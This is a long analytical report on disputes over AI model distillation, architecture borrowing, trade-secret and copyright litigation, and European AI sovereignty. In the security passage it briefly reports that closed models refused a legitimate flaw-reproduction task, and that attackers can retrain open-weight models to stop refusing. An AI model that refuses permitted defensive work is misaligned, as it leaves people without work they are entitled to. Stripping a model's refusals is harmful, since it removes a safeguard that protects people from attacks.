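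Mistral does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. When it released the weights of its newest model in October 2026, it described the model as "trained from scratch" with "clear lineage from inception to release". Training from scratch normally means starting without another model's weights, but a developer can still use another model's answers in post-training.

Tests in October 2026 gave another reason to ask about Mistral's training data. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models offered by European companies on questions that are politically sensitive in China. Asked in Chinese about the internment camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied in 69 of 70 answers that the camps existed. It never did so in French or English, and American models did so in only 2 of 138 answers. Censored Chinese web pages do not fully explain the result, because American developers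 train on them too. Mistral's training data could include answers from Chinese models, but a lack of effort to correct the model's answers in Chinese could also explain the result. Mendès France does not accuse Mistral of distillation, and the company did not reply to him.

The cause is clearer for Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state. Its developers disclosed that they had used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety training data and an Alibaba tool to filter it. Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, while EuroLLM, the European model its developers started from, never answered "no". Other training may have contributed, but this before-and-after comparison is much more informative than anything available for Mistral.

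### Who borrowed whose architecture

In early 2026 press reports quoted Mensch as saying that DeepSeek had built its models on an architecture that Mistral released first. He was referring to the mixture of experts, the design that Kimi K3 also uses. In each layer of such a model, a small component called a router scores all the experts for the current token. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

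y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the layer's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The sum covers only the chosen experts. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and chooses two, so it uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time.

Mistral released Mixtral's weights in December 2023 and published its paper on the model on 8 January 2024. DeepSeek published its paper on a design called DeepSeekMoE on 11 January. DeepSeek's engineers could have studied Mixtral's design for about a month, which was hardly long enough to devise a different one, test it at several sizes, train a model with 16 billion parameters on two trillion tokens and write up the results.

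The papers' contents are stronger evidence than their dates, because DeepSeek proposed two changes that Mixtral does not have. The first was to split each expert into several smaller ones and choose proportionally more of them. This takes no more computation but gives the router many more combinations. In DeepSeek's example, there are 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, but about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 from 64 after each expert is split into four. The second was to add shared experts, which process every token and hold common knowledge so that the others can specialise.

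Both companies built on older work. Researchers had proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google's GShard of 2020 already sent each token to two experts. Both papers compare their designs with GShard. Mensch can fairly claim that Mixtral popularized the approach among developers of open-weight models, and its success may have encouraged DeepSeek. But the features that distinguish DeepSeek-V3 come from DeepSeek's own research.

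Mistral later adopted those features itself. Its flagship has used a Chinese architecture since December 2025, as Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* points out. That model, Mistral Large 3, is very close to DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Released or described | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts to choose from | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
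| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | None |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 16 billion | 3 billion | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 128 | 4 | 1 |

Both large models have 61 layers and use a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to compress what the model stores about earlier text. The main difference is that Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled the width of each, from 2,048 units to 4,096. Its model also uses half as many experts per token, so their combined width is the same in both models (8 × 2,048 = 4 × 4,096).

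None of this means that Mistral copied DeepSeek's weights. Mistral said it trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can compare them.

Using a published design is not theft, because its owner has chosen to reveal it. A published method is no longer a trade secret, and copyright protects a paper's wording and program code but not the idea. A patent could restrict the use of a published method, but neither company has accused the other of infringing one. Neither company needed false accounts or broke a service's terms to use the other's designs. The borrower should still give credit, and Mistral owes DeepSeek more credit than the reverse.

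### The CRISPR-like discovery

Another European claim concerns research that scientists had shared with an American model. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), then narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems and finally to 20. In one of these, the gene for the enzyme lies near a long series of evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

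Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published the work, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that earlier scientific knowledge and human direction contributed more than Anthropic suggested.

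Mestre had also worried that Anthropic might have used his team's information to train later models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system, had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and did not give its molecular biologists access to them.

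The first part of the reply does not address Mestre's claim, because his team's work was unpublished. The other two parts address it, but outsiders cannot verify them. His worry was reasonable, since Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on users' conversations unless they opt out.

Claude could easily have found the system without Mestre's help. The agents searched existing DNA databases, and earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems". This prior knowledge makes the discovery look less novel, but also makes Claude less likely to have needed anyone's private notes.

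Some evidence supports Mestre's view that people contributed more than the announcement implied. Anthropic's technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the researchers directed the analysis. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. This evidence shows that people guided the work after the search, but it doesn't show that they told Claude where to look.

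Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using Claude as customers and training their own models on its answers, whereas Mestre, also a customer, asked whether Anthropic had learned from his prompts. Anthropic holds the decisive records in both disputes. Mestre's dated drafts could prove what he knew and when, but only Anthropic's training data and the agents' logs could show whether any of it reached the model.

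### How Mistral sells sovereignty

Many European customers worry less about copying than about depending on foreign companies. Mistral aimed its newest model, Mistral Large 4 (ML4), at these customers. It launched a preview on 6 October 2026 under the slogan "Built for AI sovereignty" and released the weights on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). ML4 has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

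"Sovereignty" here means that customers can run and modify the model on their own machines, or use a service that Mistral operates under European law without relying on other digital providers. They had a recent reason to want this. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly lost their best tools in June 2026, when US restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

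Mistral also presents control as a security benefit. People who defend software often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, and closed models may refuse to help. In one test of reproducing flaws, ML4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral says ML4 still refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests. But the same control also lets attackers train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

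Mensch said that ML4 outperforms Chinese models in some areas, particularly cybersecurity (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors*). Mistral's own figures support this only in part. On Artificial Analysis' index of security skills, ML4 scored 51%, ahead of Kimi K3 (41%) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (36%) but behind recent models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%). On Artificial Analysis' coding index, it was practically level with GLM-5.3 and used 47% fewer tokens per task. ML4 has therefore brought Mistral close to the Chinese open-weight developers, though the leading closed models remain ahead.

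Chinese open-weight models can meet much of the same demand, since European companies can run them in their own data centres too. One customer replaced Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi on European servers and halved its costs, Huxiu reports. In August 2026 Mistral itself began hosting GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, is on the US Entity List. A customer that hosts a Chinese model controls the current version but has no guarantee of getting the next one. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* warns that Chinese restrictions could deprive Europe of cheap alternatives to American services.

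That risk is part of Mensch's case for building models in Europe, which he made in his essay "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI. He also argued that European businesses already pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said in September that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology. Mensch has a commercial interest in the argument, but the events of June support him on the danger of losing access.

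A European model would not make Europe independent, because Mistral needs Nvidia's chips. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe's dependency was "not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure behind them.

### Where European governments stand

Neither the European Union nor any member state appears to have publicly taken a side on distillation, although the State Department told its diplomats in April 2026 to warn foreign governments about it. In August, four days after Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, Washington said it would ask its partners to choose sides, according to Le Recul.

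European governments have practical reasons to stay out of the dispute. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, an April 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that the EU had no clear, unified position on China and that European leaders feared any part of US policy could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing. A government that endorsed the accusations might later find that the Americans had dropped them.

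Europe also uses American and Chinese models. The university computing centre in Göttingen, whose AI service receives German federal money, offers researchers DeepSeek and six Qwen models, and Portugal used DeepSeek to help build Amália. The EU has to negotiate with the United States for access to the most capable systems. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, concern about this dependence was behind the Commission's plan of 7 July on AI and cybersecurity, which contains nine measures and no new legislation.

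European authorities' actions against DeepSeek have been about privacy. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. That June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China. Neither case depended on how DeepSeek had trained its models.

The EU's AI Act could produce evidence about distillation, because it requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, developers must state whether they used AI-generated data, including through distillation, and which commercially available models produced it. The rule applies to American, Chinese and European developers, whether or not the teacher model's owner gave permission. A developer could still conceal a teacher model,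 but it would risk a fine for giving false information. For ML4, the rule requires Mistral to give more detail than "clear lineage".

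## Accusations of theft that reached a court

No developer appears to have sued a foreign rival over distillation, so no judge has examined the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other accused labs. But courts have dealt with related accusations. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI secrets for Chinese companies, xAI sued OpenAI over its source code, and writers, newspapers and a music-rights society sued American labs for copying. In court the accused could see the evidence and answer it, and some accusations that had seemed strong in public failed.

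### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Less than a month after the copying began, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software that coordinates large numbers of AI chips, and he did not tell Google about his dealings with either company.

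The files described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the hardware and software that make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern any model's weights. Prosecutors said Ding had transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, but they asked the jury to rule on only 105 documents.

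Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched its network logs and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. In January 2024 the FBI found more than 1,000 of Google's confidential files in his account. Ding had also circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's computing platform with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

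This evidence is much more direct than what the American labs have published about distillation. Investigators had the files from the account of a man they could identify, along with his company's plans for using them.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage carries the longer sentence, and to prove it prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The table gives the main arguments, based on Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) and the later rulings.

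| What prosecutors had to prove | Their evidence | The defence's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents contained trade secrets | Experts said the documents would let a rival skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer | More than 160,000 employees could open many of them, and patents had disclosed some of the contents | Conviction stands |
| Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google | He uploaded more files when investors asked for technical details | He never used, transferred or sold them | Conviction stands |
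| He knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit | He applied to a state talent programme and planned to work with state-controlled bodies | Prosecutors did not connect these plans with the theft | Judge acquitted him |

The day after the verdict, an FBI official said in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, was not persuaded. At a hearing in June, he pointed out that Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, while the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September or later. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when those plans existed, but Chhabria told the prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the download was a theft.

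Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. He wrote that the trial had produced no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, and that the evidence suggested only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, but the prosecutors failed to prove even the looser connection that it does require.

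On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google almost $190,000. Ding was also fined, but reports disagree on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. The maximum prison term was ten years on each theft count. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They cited the judge's view that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company off the ground.

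Ding has appealed. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing investment firm that had given Zhisuan its seed money, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The department acted under a 2023 law on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, and did not have to prove its case to a judge first. The Ding case shows that a person at a leading American company took AI secrets for a Chinese business. It does not support the claim that Chinese frontier models depend on such secrets, since Ding's start-up built nothing with them.

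### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI had less evidence when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer. xAI alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device. It argued that OpenAI had encouraged them, because the same OpenAI recruiter had contacted several employees through the encrypted app Signal and they had downloaded files while negotiating job offers.

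Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a legal claim, so Lin did not rule on whether the engineers had taken anything. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the code, used it or offered jobs in exchange for it.

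xAI had also weakened its own case by winning an earlier one. A court order had stopped Li from starting work at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li therefore never had a chance to use xAI's code there, as the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI then added the allegation that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss his work at xAI. On 15 June Lin dismissed the claims for good. She ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and that passively receiving information is not misappropriation.

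xAI appealed on 13 July. OpenAI asked the judge the same day to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, for which she would have to find that xAI had sued in bad faith, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. By then OpenAI faced a more specific accusation. Apple had sued it on 10 July, alleging that its head of hardware told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Apple's complaint at least contains what Lin found missing from xAI's, an allegation about OpenAI's own conduct.

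An American lab that sued a Chinese one over distillation would be better placed than xAI to hold the rival company responsible. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do as part of the job, and DeepSeek's employees allegedly collected answers from American models while working for DeepSeek. In xAI's case, Li never worked for OpenAI, and Fraiture allegedly copied xAI's code before he joined OpenAI. The American lab would still have to identify the employees in court, and contractors and resellers would be harder to tie to the Chinese company.

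It would also have to prove that the rival had used the answers. Tishler describes cases in which courts accepted indirect evidence of use. In one, a rival's software contained the same odd bugs as the original. In another, an expert testified that a self-driving car company could not have developed its system independently in the ten weeks it took. A model that reproduced its teacher's rare mistakes would be similar to the shared bugs. Speed is weaker evidence against Moonshot, which must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 before it could use Claude Fable 5.

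### Authors, newspapers and musicians against the labs

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the court made the company hand over internal records, a kind of evidence that is missing from the distillation dispute. The records showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Anthropic later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

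In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, because the model used the books to learn to write something different. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude's answers reproduced their work. Alsup considered separately how Anthropic had obtained the books. He ruled that scanning books it had bought was also fair use, but that it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

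Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before it took place. American law normally sets damages at between $750 and $150,000 a work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For the roughly 480,000 works in the settlement, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only their claims about its past conduct, and can still sue if Claude's answers copy their books. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on fair use.

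Unlike the authors, *The New York Times* claims that a model's answers infringe its copyright. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had broken OpenAI's terms of use by prompting the model deceptively. Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025. In January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI give the newspapers suing it 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which would show how often ordinary users receive copied text. Neither decision settled whether the training was fair use.

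In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics, that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies, and that OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, was responsible for the answers. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, that a model that does not store copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy.

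Long, exact matches of this kind show that the text was in the training data, though not necessarily that the developer took it directly from the owner. They are much better evidence than the similar phrases and reasoning that OpenAI says it found in DeepSeek's R1.

### Whether the labs can complain about distillation

Critics reply to the American labs that companies that trained on other people's work cannot object when someone trains on theirs. The charge of hypocrisy has force. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that a developer may train on published writing without the writer's permission, because the model learns from the text and does not resell it. If so, it is hard to see why a Chinese developer that learns from Claude's answers has stolen anything. The reply rebuts the use of the word "theft" and any general claim that it is wrong to train on a company's text without its consent.

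The labs can, however, defend a narrower principle, similar to Alsup's ruling, that training on text may be acceptable even when the way the developer obtained it is not. By that standard, DeepSeek could learn from any ChatGPT answer that people have posted on the web, but could not use false names to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

Anthropic is an awkward advocate of this principle, given its pirated books. The discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them, and that collecting posts for training broke Reddit's terms. Anthropic disputes this. If Reddit is right, the case is an even closer comparison than the books, because Anthropic ignored another company's terms to gather training data, which is much of what it accuses the Chinese labs of doing. Reddit's complaint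 does not, however, involve stolen payment cards or thousands of false accounts.

Accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy would be a poor defence for Alibaba in an American court. Judges can refuse to help a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but usually only if its misconduct directly concerns the matter in dispute, and Anthropic's downloads wronged authors rather than Alibaba.

The copyright cases matter more for the rules they create. A distiller could cite Alsup's view that training is fair use. A lab suing it would prefer *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence in February 2025, a ruling that Ross appealed. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The judge gave great weight to Ross's aim to compete with Westlaw, and a distiller also wants to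 compete with the developer whose model it trains on. But human editors had written Westlaw's summaries, so copyright protected them, unlike a model's answers.

The Munich ruling implies that if a student model memorises song lyrics from ChatGPT's answers, the songwriter could have a copyright claim against the distiller even though OpenAI has none.

The labs' own conduct does not reduce the harm done to them. Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He wrote that a model could flood the market with competing works on a scale no pupil could, and that this would often defeat a fair-use defence. Meta won anyway, because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of market harm.

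Distillation fits Chhabria's concern about market harm well. A distilled model is sold to the teacher model's customers, often at a lower price, so it harms a lab more directly than AI models harm most individual writers. But the labs have not published figures for lost customers or revenue, and they earned some money from the distillers who paid for access. An American lab that sued today might meet the same objection as the writers who sued Meta, that it had too little evidence of market harm.

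The critics' reply is strongest against proposals for new laws. The usual argument for protecting a model's answers is that companies will invest less if rivals can copy the results cheaply, and writers can say the same about books. A legislature that banned training on Claude's answers without permission, while allowing Anthropic to train on novels without permission, would need another justification. The labs and US officials cite national security. Pointing to pirated books does not answer that argument, because a dangerous model is no safer if the company whose answers it was trained on behaved badly. But those who make the security argument need evidence of how much distillation adds to the danger.

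### Why no lab has sued a Chinese rival

None of the legal theories clearly covers distillation, and suing a company in China adds practical obstacles. An American plaintiff must normally deliver its complaint through a Chinese government authority, which can take a year or more. The evidence it needs is probably on servers in China, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts without official approval. The authors learned about Anthropic's pirated books because an American court could make Anthropic disclose them. Getting Moonshot's training data the same way would be much harder.

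Suing would also require the accuser to disclose sensitive information. Anthropic would have to show the other side how it linked accounts to a lab, and Alibaba's lawyers could question Anthropic's engineers about how reliable the method is. A court can keep such material from the public, but the opposing lawyers would still see it. OpenAI has withheld its evidence about Moonshot from the press for security reasons. The defendant might also ask for records of the accuser's training data, which labs have fought to keep from authors.

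Even a clear victory might bring in little money. Courts can reach a Chinese company most easily when it does business in the United States, as the radio manufacturer Hytera did. In 2020 an American jury ordered Hytera to pay Motorola Solutions about $765 million for using stolen code and trade secrets, though courts later reduced the amount. Among the accused AI developers, Alibaba is the most exposed, because its shares are listed in New York and it runs data centres in the United States. The start-ups have much less there to seize. Resellers in countries such as Singapore might be easier to sue, but a judgment against one would not stop a lab from finding another.

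Criminal charges would face a similar problem, because American prosecutors can charge an engineer in Hangzhou but have little prospect of bringing him to trial. Ding, by contrast, lived in California, so the FBI could search his home.

Given these obstacles, the lack of lawsuits is not good evidence that the accusations are false. A lab can easily publish an accusation, and it may obtain sanctions against its rival without proving the claim in court.

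## How much of China's progress the copying explains

The argument for sanctions rests partly on how much Chinese developers have gained from training their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. US officials consider distillation the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. Several researchers who build models think that it has saved the Chinese labs time and money, but that the labs' own engineering matters more.

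### The range of views

In September 2026 three US agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike who speaks of "theft", also called distillation only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

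Anthropic has made the fullest public argument that the copying had a large effect. It argues that general reasoning ability helps a model with nearly every task, so a lab that copies this ability through distillation also improves its own model in subjects it never asked about. It also says that in its own unpublished research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected.

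Differences in computing power suggest indirectly that copying helped Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that labs short of compute are unlikely to make discoveries faster than labs with plenty of it, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and the modern language model. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. If this is right, Chinese labs must have caught up largely by learning from the leaders. But they can also do that by reading published research and working out how a rival's product behaves, without training on its answers.

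Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who visited Moonshot, made the most detailed case for a smaller effect in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects on the day of Anthropic's first accusations. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. He wrote that a lab can gain a great deal from it in a field where it has little training data of its own, but much less elsewhere. Using a strong model's answers well is also a research problem, because adding them to the training data sometimes makes the student model worse.

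After Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important. Developers use another model's answers mainly for fine-tuning, an early step of post-training in which a model learns from examples. The reinforcement learning that follows now contributes more than it used to, and it requires the model to practise on its own attempts. Lambert added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who publish open sets of reasoning examples have struggled to improve them by switching to stronger teachers.

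*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' answers, compares distillation with the training data that American labs buy from human experts. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying specialists in science, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs get similar material from American models because it is much cheaper. According to the essay, Chinese labs could hire Chinese experts instead if they lost access to Claude and GPT.

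Chinese labs would need time to replace the answers they get from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author toured most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, reports that China has no data-vendor industry comparable to America's. One team tried Chinese vendors but gave up because the data was so poor. The author still expected the loss of American answers to be a temporary setback, because China could build such an industry much more easily than its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. He thought the loss would hurt independent labs such as Moonshot most, since a lab inside a large company can use data from the company's other products. Anthropic's later disclosures weaken this last point, because they attribute the largest campaign against it to Alibaba, which has more such data than almost anyone.

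The Zyphra essay says that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to grade them. But Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, Claude's contribution went beyond supplying examples to imitate. Much of this work was ordinary programming, however, which a lab that lost access to Claude could give to its engineers or another model.

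### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens, so any comparison depends on how long an exchange is. A short question and answer might take 1,000 tokens and a long programming task 25,000, the top of the range in Lambert's estimate.

The table applies both figures to the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba in September. It compares the totals with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported using to pretrain V3 and the about 4.3 billion tokens of examples it reported using to fine-tune R1 and its smaller student models.

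| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Compared with V3's pretraining data | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (three labs) | 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.1% | 4 times |
| 16 million (three labs) | 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | 93 times |
| 151 million (Alibaba) | 1,000 | 151 billion | 1% | 35 times |
| 151 million (Alibaba) | 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 26% | 880 times |

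The higher assumption of 25,000 tokens per exchange is probably too high for Alibaba. It sent nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day, which at that length would total about 75 billion tokens and cost about $750,000 at $10 per million tokens. Long exchanges also contain much repeated text, because programming software resends the whole conversation with each new request. The US agencies' figures suggest short exchanges. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges" since 2024, which, read literally, is about 1,000 tokens per exchange.

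R1's training examples averaged 5,355 tokens, a reasonable middle value that gives about 86 billion tokens for the three labs and 800 billion for Alibaba. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to their technical report, so 800 billion would be about 2% of that.

The share is small because a model learns language and facts in pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens of varied text. A few hundred billion tokens of answers, mostly about programming and reasoning, cannot replace that text. The answers could matter more towards the end of pretraining, when developers switch to a smaller amount of better data. According to the Zyphra essay, reasoning examples from a frontier model are especially useful at this point.

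Fine-tuning needs far less data because the base model already has most of the knowledge, and the examples mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Alibaba could have filled a set that size by keeping 1% of its exchanges. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable.

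The labs differ greatly, however. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in the February disclosure were ample for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 150,000 were less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used for R1, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. (Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July.)

Claude's answers could therefore have supplied all the fine-tuning examples for some Chinese models. Even then, most of those models' ability may have come from elsewhere, because reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can take a model far beyond its examples. The totals leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed and answers from other companies' models, but they include many exchanges that were used to grade or clean data and never became examples.

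### What Chinese documents show

Reuters looked for evidence that did not come from the accusers. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November 2026. AsiaOne, which carried the report, describes three of the papers in some detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.
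- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models.
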